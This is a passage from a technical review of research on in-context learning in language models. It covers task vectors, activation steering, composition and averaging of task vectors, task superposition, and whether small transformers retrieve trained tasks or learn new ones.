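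Many of the remaining features were clearly related to the task. An antonym feature, for example, is active on the word "and" in "hot and cold", just before the opposite appears. Kharlapenko and colleagues call these task-execution features. In prompts with demonstrations, 89.8% of their activity fell on the arrows, where the model is about to answer. Adding a single one of these features usually improved one task without affecting unrelated ones. Several translation tasks, however, shared a general feature and seemed to need a second one to specify the language.

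Kharlapenko and colleagues then traced which features affect the answer and found a group that acts earlier, the task-detection features. These become active once an example is complete, and 96.8% of their activity fell on the outputs of the demonstrations, such as "cold". The detection features worked best at layer 11, one layer before the execution features. When the researchers removed detection features and kept the attention patterns fixed, the matching execution features became much less active. The link was weak on two tasks, naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its "-ing" form.

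A detection feature activates on the output "cold" because the demonstration pairs opposites. Attention heads carry this information to the final arrow, where an execution feature activates. This agrees with the finding that function-vector heads attend mostly to the outputs of the demonstrations.

The word "execution" slightly overstates what the feature does, though. The feature is active at layer 12, when the model is about to do the task, and six layers remain in which to find the answer. The cleaning method also optimises for success at the task, and it often made the vector work better than before. The features it keeps can therefore cause the behaviour, but they may not be exactly the ones that caused it in the original run. They are also only part of the mechanism. Keeping about 500 of the most important combinations of feature and token type recovered about 60% of the model's performance,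 even though the search covered only the later layers.

### Does a trigger imply a stored program?

The antonym feature that is active before "cold" in a demonstration is also active in ordinary web text, in phrases such as "fresh and traditional". The autoencoder learned this feature from training data that contained no prompts with demonstrations. For familiar tasks like giving antonyms, the demonstrations seem to activate something the model already uses when it reads and writes ordinary text.

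Nadaf offers statistical support for the same idea. Within each of the six models, the vector tended to work better on tasks that the model did better without it, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.87. Nadaf takes this as confirmation that vectors redirect existing abilities rather than teach new ones.

That conclusion is plausible, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The score with the vector is the best over many strengths and layers, and at least one of those settings will usually barely change the model's answers. The best score can therefore rarely fall far below the score without the vector, so a task that starts at 80% is almost certain to end high, whatever the vector does.

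The test prompts also named the task, as in "The opposite of big is", so the vector didn't have to identify it. Average accuracy still rose by 25 to 41 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from showing the model what form the answer should take. The model's accuracy with demonstrations would be a better measure of its existing ability, because demonstrations also show that form.

Differences between models are stronger evidence. When the task was to name a thing's category, such as "animal" for "dog", the vector scored 90.2% in the base version of Gemma and 8.5% in the base version of Llama. The extraction method was the same, so the difference must come from what each model can do with its vector.

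If a vector can only trigger what is already in the model, that fits the stored-program reading, since a reference is useless if the function it refers to doesn't exist. It also fits a general procedure, which needs a trigger too. A pocket calculator, for example, has one multiplication routine, which does nothing until someone presses "× 3". Those keystrokes add no ability to the calculator, but they can make it triple a number that nobody has typed into it before.

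The "3" in this example is an input to the routine, not a reference to it. A task vector could work either way. In Hendel and colleagues' formula, f(x; θ), the later layers f apply the vector θ to the query x. If θ is a reference, f contains a separate program for each task and θ picks one. If θ is an input, f is a single routine that uses the numbers in θ. Both versions could give identical answers on tasks from training, so neither the drop in late layers nor the correlation with existing ability distinguishes them.

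The small transformers that Yang, Lin and colleagues trained on linear problems come closest to the second case, because their vectors partly estimated the numbers in each new rule. But those networks had learned only linear problems. In language models, the evidence suggests a mixture. The offset that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" is specific to capitals, but the model also adds offsets for capitalisation and the past tense. Several translation tasks likewise share one feature and differ in the language.

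Shared parts count against the idea that every task has its own stored program, but they are compatible with Chollet's version, in which a general translation program could take "French" as an input, just as his poem-rewriting program takes "Shakespeare". To distinguish such a program from general computation, an experiment would have to give the model an input it could not have seen in training, such as the rules of an invented language.

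## Adding and mixing task vectors

Task vectors are lists of numbers, so researchers can add, subtract and average them and see how the model behaves. These experiments test whether mixing two vectors gives an in-between program or a combination of both tasks, which is one of the clearest disagreements between the two readings.

Much of the evidence is called "interpolation", which can mean three things. Suppose one vector makes a model give opposites, another makes it translate into French, and the query is "big".

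- Averaging the vectors means inserting ½v(opposites) + ½v(French). This is something a researcher does to a hidden state, and it could lead to any output.
- Blending the output distributions means that the model gives half of its probability to "small" and half to "grand".
- Composing the operations means that the model finds the opposite and then translates it, which gives "petit".

Blending tasks can't compose them. Neither opposites nor French translation gives "petit" for "big", so no choice of weights in the formula from Xie and colleagues does either. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) similarly argue in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* that a model cannot directly select a task that had zero probability in training. The model could still perform such a task by doing familiar tasks one after another, although the errors of the steps accumulate. Their analysis assumes the sequence of steps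 is given and doesn't explain how a model would find it.

### Arithmetic with list tasks

Todd and colleagues tested composition with tasks on short lists. For the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", they used four tasks:

| Task | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| First-Copy | Italy |
| First-Capital | Rome |
| Last-Copy | France |
| Last-Capital | Paris |

They extracted function vectors for the first three tasks and used them to calculate a vector for Last-Capital:

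v(Last-Capital) = v(Last-Copy) + v(First-Capital) − v(First-Copy)

If every vector were the sum of two parts, one for which item to pick and one for what to do with it, then (last + copy) + (first + capital) − (first + copy) would exactly equal last + capital, the vector for giving the capital of the last item. This calculation has the same form as word2vec's king − man + woman. The minus sign takes the result outside the region between the three vectors, so it isn't an average of them.

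They did this for eight tasks in GPT-J. The scores below count every query, including those that the model gets wrong with demonstrations.

| Task, applied to the last item | Ten demonstrations | Extracted vector | Calculated vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise the first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Capitalise the word | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Country to capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Product to company | 35% | 30% | 41% |
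| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The calculated vector beat the one extracted from demonstrations of the full task on every task except French, though only negligibly on plurals. On three tasks it also beat the ten demonstrations. The result for capitals is the most striking, because the vector nearly doubled the model's accuracy even though none of the prompts used to make it were about the capital of the last country.

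As with Hendel and colleagues' next-letter task, a vector can outperform the demonstrations without outperforming every prompt. GPT-J clearly knew many of the capitals, so it probably scored low with demonstrations because it had trouble inferring the task from them.

Todd and colleagues suggest that different mechanisms select a word from the context and transform it, so a vector can trigger one of each kind. That would explain why the arithmetic can work, but not why it fails for French and antonyms and succeeds for capitals. All eight tasks also consist of choosing a position and then applying one transformation, so the experiment doesn't test whether two transformations can combine.

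*Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that similar analogies also work on differences between model weights. In that case, however, the sum changes the model itself, as in Ilharco and colleagues' older sense of "task vector".

### Adding two transformations

In *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a vector for each task in Llama 3 8B by gradient descent on ten input-output pairs. They added the vector for antonyms or synonyms to the vector for translation and asked the model for the opposite or synonym of an English word in French or German. For comparison, they trained a new vector directly on ten examples of each combined task.

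The last column below is the product of the two separate vectors' scores. It is a rough estimate of the expected score if the model did both steps and they failed independently.

| Combined task | Sum of two vectors | Newly trained vector | Product of separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym in French | 32% | 55% | 41% |
| Antonym in German | 24% | 55% | 32% |
| Synonym in French | 64% | 77% | 28% |
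| Synonym in German | 60% | 78% | 22% |

On antonyms, the sum gets roughly three quarters of the accuracy expected from two independent steps. That is decent evidence of composition, since a model that only translated "big" or only gave its opposite would be wrong. These scores count only exact matches. When GPT-4 judged whether answers were acceptable, the sum scored 73% for French antonyms but only 31% for German ones.

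The synonym scores are suspiciously high, at more than double the product. A word and its synonym often have the same translation ("big" and "large" can both be "grand"), so the model may have scored well just by translating the query.

Nguyen and colleagues' comparison with ordinary prompts is hard to trust. Prompts with ten demonstrations gave 0% exact matches on antonyms, a task that an older Llama model did well in Hendel and colleagues' tests. Nguyen and colleagues also trained their vectors instead of extracting them from a prompt. Their results therefore show that later layers can act on two added signals at once, but not that a model reading demonstrations would build a combined task this way.

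### One vector on new sentences

Recombination can also happen in the query. A person who understands "The cat didn't chase the dog" also understands "The dog didn't chase the cat". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn called this ability systematicity in 1988, and argued that a system has it only if its internal representations have the right structure. Correct answers alone don't show that a model has this structure, because they could come from memorised fragments.

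Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, used function vectors and task vectors to look for such a representation. They tested GPT-J and Qwen3-4B on sentences from reviews, with combinations of words that did not occur in the demonstrations. One task was to find the word that marks the negation, such as "not", and the other was to find the negation's scope, the part of the sentence it affects. In "I do not call customer service often", the scope is "call customer service often".

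Their scores count only sentences that a model handled correctly with ten demonstrations. On those sentences, vectors for finding the negation word scored about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. Vectors for finding the scope scored between 0 and 50%, depending on the model and the form of the answer.

The success on negation words is weaker than it looks, because always answering "not" would have scored 64.7%. With ten demonstrations, GPT-J found the right word in 62.0% of sentences and Qwen3-4B in 64.3%. A vector that only made "not" more likely, whatever the sentence, could therefore do well on this test.

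The failure on scope is also ambiguous. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest either that it is hard for a vector to specify copying out several words or that the models do not grasp scope. One of their formats asked only for the last word of the scope, and vectors did little there too, so the length of the answer can't be the whole explanation. But even with real demonstrations, Qwen3-4B scored 32.6% in that format and GPT-J 24.5%. Always giving the last word of the sentence would have scored 56.9%, so the models may have had little understanding of scope for a vector to capture.

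The study also tests something narrower than composition, since it applies one vector to new sentences and never combines two. Its authors relax the definition of systematicity because the models may have seen the reviews in training.

### Prompts that mix several tasks

If a prompt contains demonstrations of different tasks, a model could perform one of them, blend them or apply a rule that covers them all. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tested this on GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B. Each prompt had 20 demonstrations of each of three or four tasks, in random order, followed by one query. In one set, the tasks were to add two numbers and give the result in digits, English, French or Spanish. In another, they were to name a country's capital, name its continent or capitalise the country's name.

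Xiong and colleagues then measured the probability each model gave to each task's correct answer. For the query "91 + 83", Llama 3 70B gave the four forms of the sum 52%, 13%, 11% and 22%. In all three models, the median probability was more than negligible for at least two tasks in every set. They call this task superposition.

The models rarely divided their probability equally among the tasks, even though the demonstrations were divided equally. Llama 3 favoured digits, Qwen favoured English, and GPT-3.5 strongly favoured capital cities over the other country tasks. When the tasks were to give the first or last letter of a word in upper or lower case, all three models gave the last letter almost no probability.

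Superposition is blending in the sense defined above. To give probability to both "Paris" and "Europe", a model must find both answers in a single pass, so it does carry out several tasks in parallel. But it writes only one answer. Xiong and colleagues found that after the first token, the model usually continues with a single task, which they call generation collapse. They also describe giving a sum in French as a composition of addition and translation, but the prompts contained demonstrations of sums in French, so the model did not have to combine the two tasks without an example.

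The best evidence about intermediate programs comes from small models, with about 86 million weights, that Xiong and colleagues trained from scratch. One model learned ten tasks, adding 0 through adding 9, and each training prompt contained only one task. Xiong's team then gave it prompts that mixed "add 2" with "add 6".

When the demonstrations mixed adding 2 with adding 6, the model split its probability between the two answers, roughly in proportion to each task's share of the demonstrations. It did not add 4, although it had learned that task and fitting a single constant to the mixed examples by least squares would give 4. A model that picked characters from a string behaved the same way. Both models evidently weighed the tasks they had learned and did not move to a point between them.

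Xiong and colleagues gave pretrained Qwen-1.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, a prompt with ten examples of each of six operations on a number, such as doubling and squaring it. Bigger models generally ranked more of the correct answers among their top six, and the probabilities they gave those answers were closer to the proportions of the examples in the prompt.

### Averaging the vectors themselves

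Mixing tasks in the demonstrations changes the task vector. Xiong and colleagues extracted vectors from Llama 3 8B for prompts with different mixtures and plotted them in two dimensions. Vectors for a mixture of two tasks fell roughly on the line between the vectors for the separate tasks, at a point that depended on the proportions. The vector for an equal mixture of three tasks fell near the middle of the three separate vectors.

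This is expected if a task vector is a weighted sum of contributions from the demonstrations, as *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures and the reconstruction experiments in Gemma-2 suggest. The plot alone is weaker evidence because it shows only the two axes that best separate the groups, and points that lie on a line in those two dimensions may be far from a line when the thousands of others are included.

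Xiong and colleagues therefore also inserted averages directly, using

v = λ · v(task 1) + (1 − λ) · v(task 2)

where λ sets the proportions. In one test, the query was two numbers separated by a symbol and the two tasks were to copy the first number and to copy the second. In another, the tasks were to translate a number into German and into Italian. As λ changed, probability moved from one task's answer to the other's. Averaging the vectors thus produced blended outputs, much as mixing the demonstrations did.

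With averaged vectors, the probabilities followed λ less closely than with the other method, and irrelevant outputs received more of the total probability. For German and Italian, the irrelevant outputs together received a large share, although the two correct answers were usually still the model's top two. Xiong and colleagues conclude that averaging is enough to produce superposition but does not fully explain it.

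These results don't appear to show a new program between the two tasks. The blend could count as intermediate behaviour, but only in the weak sense that the model sometimes does one task and sometimes the other. Arithmetic would be a sharper test. If averaging the vectors for "add 2" and "add 6" made a model add 4, that would support Chollet's picture far better than a mixture of two languages does. The average could also reflect how strongly the demonstrations support each task, a possibility the next section discusses.

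### When the model has to do one step after another

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, tested whether demonstrations of two operations help a model to do both in sequence. They used 12 open models with 7 to 70 billion weights and invented symbols for the operations. A "*" before two words means replacing each with its opposite, and a "#" after them means swapping their order:

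- "* Dry Lie" gives "Wet Stand"
- "Sad Less #" gives "Less Sad"
- "* Rich Humble #" should give "Proud Poor"

Demonstrations of the combined task helped, but demonstrations of the separate operations usually made the models worse at combining them. Llama 13B's accuracy fell by 7.5% on average when demonstrations of each separate operation increased from 2 to 30. With more examples of opposites in the prompt, the models more often gave the opposites without swapping them, blending the tasks instead of composing them.

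Part of the problem was that the models matched the query to examples by symbol, and "* Rich Humble #" shares a symbol with both kinds of simple example. The models did better when Liu and colleagues rewrote the simple examples as combined ones with a step missing and marked the gap. So the models had the skills available but failed to work out where to apply each one.

Models also often fail to combine familiar operations. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave models ten demonstrations of tasks such as finding the birth year of a book's author. They measured how often a model could do each step separately but got the combination wrong. The rate fell from 72% in the Llama 3 model with 1 billion weights to 39% in the one with 405 billion. It was 49% in GPT-4o and 18% in o4-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering. The reason for o4-mini's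 lower rate is hard to determine because OpenAI has not released its weights.

The 3-billion-weight Llama 3 succeeded in two ways. When it gave antonyms in Spanish, the logit lens showed the English antonym in the middle layers and then the Spanish word. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never appeared. The intermediate answer tended to be missing on tasks where a single offset leads from the input word to the answer (r² = 0.65 between the two measures).

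A direct route from film to year is close to a stored program for that particular combination, while a route through the antonym looks like two reusable operations in sequence. The name's absence from the logit lens results does not prove that the model skipped the step, since the logit lens can miss information, but other methods that Khandelwal and Pavlick tried gave consistent results.

If the model works in steps, a vector from the middle layers may hold only part of the task. In *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with prompts that demonstrated two-step tasks, such as turning "fast" into "Slow" by finding the opposite and capitalising it. They patched the average hidden state at the last token of these prompts into zero-shot prompts for each step alone. A strength of 1 means the patch restored the full accuracy that demonstrations of that step would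 give.

| Two-step task | Strength for step 1 | Strength for step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym, then capitalise | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Country's capital, then lower case | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Antonym, then Spanish | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Pick the last item, then name its capital | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Pick the adjective, then antonym | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| Pick the last item, then first letter | 0.29 | 1.01 |

These figures are for Llama 3.1 8B and average 0.66. In every row, one step transfers almost completely and the other only in part. Yang, Li and colleagues chose the best layer for each step separately, so the two numbers in each row may come from different hidden states. A state that carried the whole task should make the model answer "Slow" even when the correct answer is "slow", so the score of 0.92 on antonyms suggests a layer where the model had not yet picked up the capitalisation.

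A further experiment supports that interpretation. The researchers blocked attention to the demonstrations from a certain layer onwards. The model often gave the answer to only one step when the block began at an early layer, but could give the final answer when it began later. Adding two vectors at a single layer may therefore poorly reproduce what the model does on two-step tasks, because the model normally collects the parts of the task at different depths.

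### A function in pieces

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), by Ye, Jia and Ren, tests whether models can add an unexpected step to a familiar task. The demonstrations are wrong sums, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", so the right continuation of "3+3=" is 7. All six models tested, with 7 to 14 billion weights, learned to do this to some degree, and Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 were almost perfect after eight demonstrations.

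In Gemma-2 9B, Ye and colleagues traced the extra "+1" step to six attention heads in late layers. With 16 demonstrations, the model got 86% of the sums right. When they replaced those heads' outputs with outputs from a prompt of ordinary sums, the model went back to ordinary addition every time. So the heads carry only the "+1", and the model does the addition elsewhere.

The outputs of nine heads together produce the full "+1" operation, each contributing only part of it. For a number x, one head raises the score of x + 1, another lowers the score of x − 1, another lowers the score of x, and another raises the scores of all digits above x. Here the model itself adds partial vectors to specify a function, which is close to what we would expect under the general-computation reading. In Llama 2 7B, these heads do not overlap with the function-vector heads, and Ye and colleagues suggest that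 the late heads contribute only when a task has a late step.

The model uses the same heads to shift letters in a cipher and to move multiple-choice answers along by one. These heads also help with base-8 addition, where the base-10 answer to a two-digit sum needs adjusting only if a digit carries over. The model made needless adjustments in 7% of the sums that needed none. In the two kinds of sum that needed one, it failed to make the right adjustment 84% and 83% of the time. It could add a small constant shift to ordinary addition, but it mostly failed to learn when to apply it.

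## What happens when the task was not in the training data

The two readings differ most on tasks that were not in the training data. On the stored-program reading, a model given a new task falls back on tasks it knows, while on the general-computation reading it can work out the new one. But nobody can show that a large language model's training data contained nothing like a given unusual task. This is true even of wrong sums like "1+1=3", which are rare in ordinary text but may have had some equivalent in Gemma-2's training data. To be certain of what a model was trained on, researchers train small transformers from scratch on data that they generate themselves.

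### Retrieving a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated the two possibilities that Brown and colleagues had left open for GPT-3, task recognition (another name for task retrieval) and task learning.

In *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear rules, as Garg and colleagues had done, but varied how many different rules the training data contained. With few rules, the transformer memorised them, but above a threshold it learned to fit new rules from the examples in the prompt.

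Both papers predate the work on task vectors, so they left open what the two modes look like inside a model.

### Two familiar dice and a new one

Suppose a model has trained on sequences of rolls from two loaded dice. Die A rolls a six half the time, and die B one time in ten. Each training sequence came from one die, and the two dice were used equally often. The model now reads a new sequence and has to predict the chance that the next roll is a six.

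A model that retrieves tasks works out which die it is probably seeing. Suppose the sequence so far is one six and one other number:

- Die A gives this result with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25.
- Die B gives it with probability 1/10 × 9/10 = 0.09.
- The belief in die A is therefore 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09) = 0.735, or about 0.74.
- The predicted chance of a six is 0.735 × 0.5 + 0.265 × 0.1 = 0.39.

This is the formula from Xie and colleagues with only two concepts in the sum. If the rolls come from die A or die B, no other method predicts better on average.

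Suppose the rolls come from a third die, which shows six nine times in ten. Any mixture of 0.5 and 0.1 lies between those numbers, so retrieval can never predict 0.9. Extra rolls don't help, because they only raise the probability the model assigns to die A.

A model that counts can handle the third die. If n of the t rolls so far were sixes, the counting rule predicts

chance of a six = (n + 1) / (t + 6)

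Adding these numbers has the same effect as having already seen each of the six faces once, which keeps the rule from giving extreme estimates after one or two rolls.

| Rolls so far | Source of the rolls | Retrieval predicts | Counting predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 six in 2 | Die A or die B | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 90 sixes in 100 | A die that shows six 9 times in 10 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 30 sixes in 100 | A die that shows six 3 times in 10 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

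The last row is the most relevant to Chollet's idea of programs that lie between stored ones. The right answer does lie between the two trained tasks, since an equal mixture of die A and die B would predict exactly 0.3. Retrieval misses it because a sequence with 30 sixes in 100 rolls is more than 1,200 times as likely under die A as under die B, so nearly all the weight goes to die A. The weights measure how probable each trained task is, and the method does not search for the blend that fits best.

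Counting is closely related to retrieval, because Bayes' theorem also gives the counting rule if the candidates are all possible dice, instead of just A and B, and all are equally likely at the start. So in this example, learning differs from retrieval in that its candidates are the whole family of tasks, instead of just the ones from training.

### A task vector defined by averages

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* tests which of these rules a trained transformer follows, and where in its hidden states the rule operates. Its main experiments use three families of tasks:

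- Dice with six faces, each die with its own random probabilities.
- Linear rules with six weights, y = w · x, plus a little random noise.
- Markov chains over six symbols. A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the chances for the next symbol depend only on the current one.

The transformers are small. The ones for dice and Markov chains have six layers and hidden states of 128 numbers, and the one for linear rules has 16 layers.

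Hendel and colleagues took as their task vector whatever hidden state they found at the last arrow. The new definition uses averages instead. For task k, at a given layer and for very long sequences,

θₖ = (average hidden state on sequences from task k) − (average hidden state on all sequences)

The researchers estimated these averages from 1,024 sequences per task. They then proposed that, in a model that knows three tasks, every hidden state splits up as

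h ≈ μ + (β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + β₃θ₃) + ν

Here μ is the average state at that position, and ν depends only on the current token. The weights β are nonnegative and add up to 1, so the bracketed part is a convex combination of the task vectors. The proposal's strongest claim is that each β equals the Bayesian belief in its task. In the two-dice example, the bracketed part would be 0.74θ(A) + 0.26θ(B) after one six and one other roll.

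Three task vectors form the corners of a triangle. The state should start near the middle, when all three tasks are equally likely, and move towards one corner as evidence comes in.

The trained models behaved much like this. In a middle layer of the Markov-chain model, the chain with the largest β was also the most probable chain under the exact Bayesian calculation at every position tested. The β values accounted for 98% of the variation in the true beliefs, compared with 16% for random vectors of the same length. In later layers, the β values matched the beliefs even more closely, but the formula for the whole hidden state became less accurate. It accounted for only 60% and 52% of the variation in the last two layers, where the state mostly encodes the prediction for the next token.

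To test whether the weights cause the predictions, the researchers overwrote them with random ones and measured the KL divergence between the model's output and the corresponding mixture of the three tasks' predictions. Overwriting the weights reduced the divergence from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains and from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice. Predicting from only the most probable of the three chains would have left a divergence of 0.09, so the model does more than that. When the researchers swapped the vectors of two chains, the divergence was 0.14, so the individual corners matter as well as the plane they lie in.

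This is the clearest evidence so far of a smooth space of tasks in which intermediate points have a meaning, but it does not settle whether such a point is a new program. For dice, blending the outputs of two tasks gives the same predictions as a single die with in-between probabilities, so the predictions cannot show which of the two the model is doing. The arithmetic example does allow a test, because blending the outputs of "add 2" and "add 6" never gives the answer for "add 4".

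### What happens when rare tasks multiply

To study new tasks, the researchers changed the training mix so that three main tasks supplied 90% of the sequences and a pool of up to 1,024 rare tasks from the same family shared the other 10%. They tested each model on freshly generated tasks, which could not have been in either group.

They compared the predictions with those of an ideal retriever and an ideal learner. For dice, the ideal learner is the counting rule. For Markov chains, it counts what followed each symbol earlier in the sequence. For linear rules, it is ridge regression, a version of least squares that favours small weights.

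Models trained on few rare tasks were closer to the ideal retriever. Models trained on many moved closer to the ideal learner as training went on, and they did well on new tasks. This pattern held in all three families and is evidence against the strongest form of Chollet's hypothesis, that performance depends only on familiarity, at least for tasks that share a family. A model with 1,024 rare tasks saw each one in only about 0.01% of its training sequences, and it came to use a method that covered them all.

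The number of tasks may not be the cause of the switch away from retrieval, because each rare task also gets less training data as the pool grows. The researchers tested this on Markov chains by increasing the pool's share of the data as it grew, so that each chain's share stayed the same. The model then stayed closer to retrieval with up to 256 rare chains, whereas in the original experiment it had switched at about 150. The researchers conclude that the switch comes from the shrinking amount of data per task. However, the preference for retrieval was weakest at 256 chains, and the experiment could not go much further, since 1,024 chains at that share would have needed more than all of the training data. The number of tasks could still have some effect of its own.

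Widening the model's hidden state from 32 numbers to 512 also moved the switch, from about 32 rare chains to about 390.

### Separate directions for trained and new tasks

The three main tasks span a two-dimensional plane. A die has five degrees of freedom, because its six probabilities must add up to 1. A model that put every possible die on the plane would have to place dice that need very different predictions close together. The study uses this to prove that a good learner's hidden states must leave the plane when the tasks vary in far more ways than the plane has dimensions. Five is not far more than two, so the theorem may guarantee little for these experiments.

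The proof also doesn't establish the direction in which the hidden states leave the plane. In the trained models, they left almost at right angles to it. With 1,024 rare tasks, the plane accounted for hardly any of the variation in the hidden states on new tasks, but with few rare tasks it accounted for a lot. Low overlap is weak evidence by itself, because in 128 dimensions almost any random direction is nearly at right angles to a given plane.

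The better evidence comes from removing parts of the hidden state. The researchers removed either the plane of the main task vectors or a small set of directions at right angles to it, chosen by searching for those that matter most for rare tasks. The table shows how much of the in-context gain, the improvement in the model's predictions from reading the sequence, each removal destroyed. At 100% the sequence no longer helps, and above 100% the model does worse than if it had ignored the sequence.

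| Task family | Plane removed: main tasks | Plane removed: new tasks | Other directions removed: main tasks | Other directions removed: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 99.6% |
| Linear rules | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and use it to argue that two abilities depend on separate systems. Here both abilities are in a single network, and each removal destroys one and leaves the other almost intact. Removing random directions lowered performance by 2 to 3%. A simple linear readout could also recover running statistics of the sequence from the directions for new tasks, which is the kind of information a learner needs.

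The result is a little less clean than the table suggests. When the researchers removed the directions for new tasks, they subtracted more of them than the state contained, which pushes the state the opposite way instead of just deleting them. The separation also holds only in the middle layers. In the early layers of the linear-rule model, the same change damaged the main tasks as well, and in the last layers the two kinds of task share the signal for the next token.

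### A task with no task vector

The definition of θₖ assumes that the hidden state settles on long sequences, so that the task and the current token nearly determine it. The same study includes a case where this assumption fails.

One experiment uses strings of 20 balanced brackets, in which every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket. Each of the 16,796 such strings counts as a task. The training sequences place the brackets, in order, among random digits. For example, the shorter string "(())" might appear as "3 ( 0 ( 5 2 ) )". A small transformer learned to predict these sequences almost as well as possible.

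The model's hidden states never settled. At points where a bracket had to match one much earlier, the hidden string and the last three brackets together explained almost none of the variation in those states. Knowing how many brackets were still open left 58 to 84% unexplained, and only the full list of brackets so far reduced this to about 3%. The model was evidently storing the whole history, so an average over long sequences describes none of its states.

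The failure occurs when no window of fixed length is enough, as with nested brackets. Long memory alone does not cause it. With Markov chains in which the next symbol depends on as many as ten earlier ones, the triangle and the separate directions were still there, provided the analysis accounted for a window of that length.

A model has to keep its place when it recites a particular string of brackets, which is arguably closer to a text than to a task. But models also have to keep track of what is still open in much of what people ask them to do, such as writing code with nested blocks. The researchers say it remains unclear which natural data have a compact summary of the task.

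### Traces in pretrained models

The study then looks for the same geometry in 12 pretrained models from seven families, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. The familiar tasks are 12 word tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection, each paired with an unnatural variant, such as giving the first letter of the word, writing the word twice, or spelling the answer backwards.

In 11 models, the 12 task vectors accounted for about 51 to 67% of the variation in hidden states on the familiar tasks and at most 12% on the unnatural ones. The exception was Gemma-3-4B, whose hidden states overlapped the task vectors about equally on both kinds of task. After four demonstrations, the weights on the task vectors were enough to identify the right one of five tasks at least 97% of the time.

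The low overlap on unnatural tasks does not show that these models use separate directions for learning. In a control, ordinary prose that contained no task also had close to zero overlap with the task vectors in those 11 models, so low overlap is what one would expect of any text that is not one of the 12 tasks. It is also doubtful that the unnatural tasks are all new, since a model trained on web text has probably seen lists of words with their first letters and puzzles that reverse a word.

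Oddly, the geometry also appeared in models that got most of the answers wrong. With 20 demonstrations, median first-token accuracy across the tasks was only 8% for Llama 3 8B and 17% for Llama 3.1 8B. Those scores are surprisingly low for such simple tasks, so the test may have undercounted correct answers. If the scores are right, a tidy set of task vectors is weak evidence that the model can do the task.

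The weights also respond to evidence more slowly than Bayesian inference would. After one demonstration, they identified the correct task out of five no better than chance, although a single pair such as "hot: cold" should be enough to choose antonyms over French translation, past tense, plurals and the countries of landmarks.

A further test replaced tasks with personas. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct read up to 128 statements by one character, and the researchers measured where its hidden state lay among the vectors for psychopathy, agreeableness and interest in science. The weight on psychopathy rose from 0.33 with no statements to 0.60 after 16 and 0.95 after 128. When they mixed statements from two characters, the weight closely followed the proportions (a correlation of 0.985). They interpret this as a graded belief, but averaging the statements' representations would give a similar result.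 The true probabilities are unknown here, so the comparison that worked in the small models is not possible.

The researchers acknowledge that all of their evidence from pretrained models is observational. They did not steer a pretrained model along its task vectors or remove either set of directions from one.

### Two circuits for Markov chains

The geometry study describes where the two modes lie in the hidden state but explains little about how a transformer computes them. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trace the computation in a two-layer transformer. They trained it on sequences from a fixed set of K Markov chains over ten symbols, then tested it on both those chains and new ones.

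When the transformer generalised, it used an induction head, which here averages over all the symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the current one. This is the counting rule for Markov chains, which works equally well on chains from training and on new ones.

When the transformer memorised, it used a different circuit, which Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring symbols into a vector, the second attention layer averages these vectors, and the last feed-forward block uses the average together with the current symbol to make the prediction:

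φ = average of λ(previous symbol, current symbol) over the sequence

prediction = ψ(current symbol, φ)

The average φ is a task vector. When Gibson and colleagues patched the φ from a sequence of chain B into a sequence of chain A, the transformer predicted as if it were reading chain B. A linear readout of φ recovered the probability of each trained chain more accurately than it recovered how often one symbol followed another. This is consistent with the triangle, where a state's position represents beliefs about the trained tasks.

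Which circuit appears depends on the number of chains and on the length of training:

| Number of chains in training | What the transformer does |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | It memorises the chains and fails on new ones. |
| About 94 to about 7,000 | It first learns to generalise, then goes over to memorising if training continues long enough. |
| Above about 7,000 | It learns to generalise and should keep doing so. |

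The lower threshold depends on which circuit forms first. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorising takes longer with more chains. Slowing the induction head's formation roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the last feed-forward block the identity of the current chain, which makes memorising easier, raised the threshold about tenfold. At the threshold, runs that differed only in random seed ended up with different circuits.

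The upper threshold seems to reflect how many chains the network has room to store and look up. Its estimate is less certain because it comes from extrapolating how long the transformer took to start memorising. A second method gave an estimate of about 5,000.

The middle row of the table seems to contradict the geometry study, in which longer training favoured learning. The two results may be compatible, since both studies found that a model memorises once it has had enough data on each task. The geometry study stopped training after about 30,000 steps and gave its rare tasks only a tenth of the data, so its models may not have reached the point where memorising takes over.

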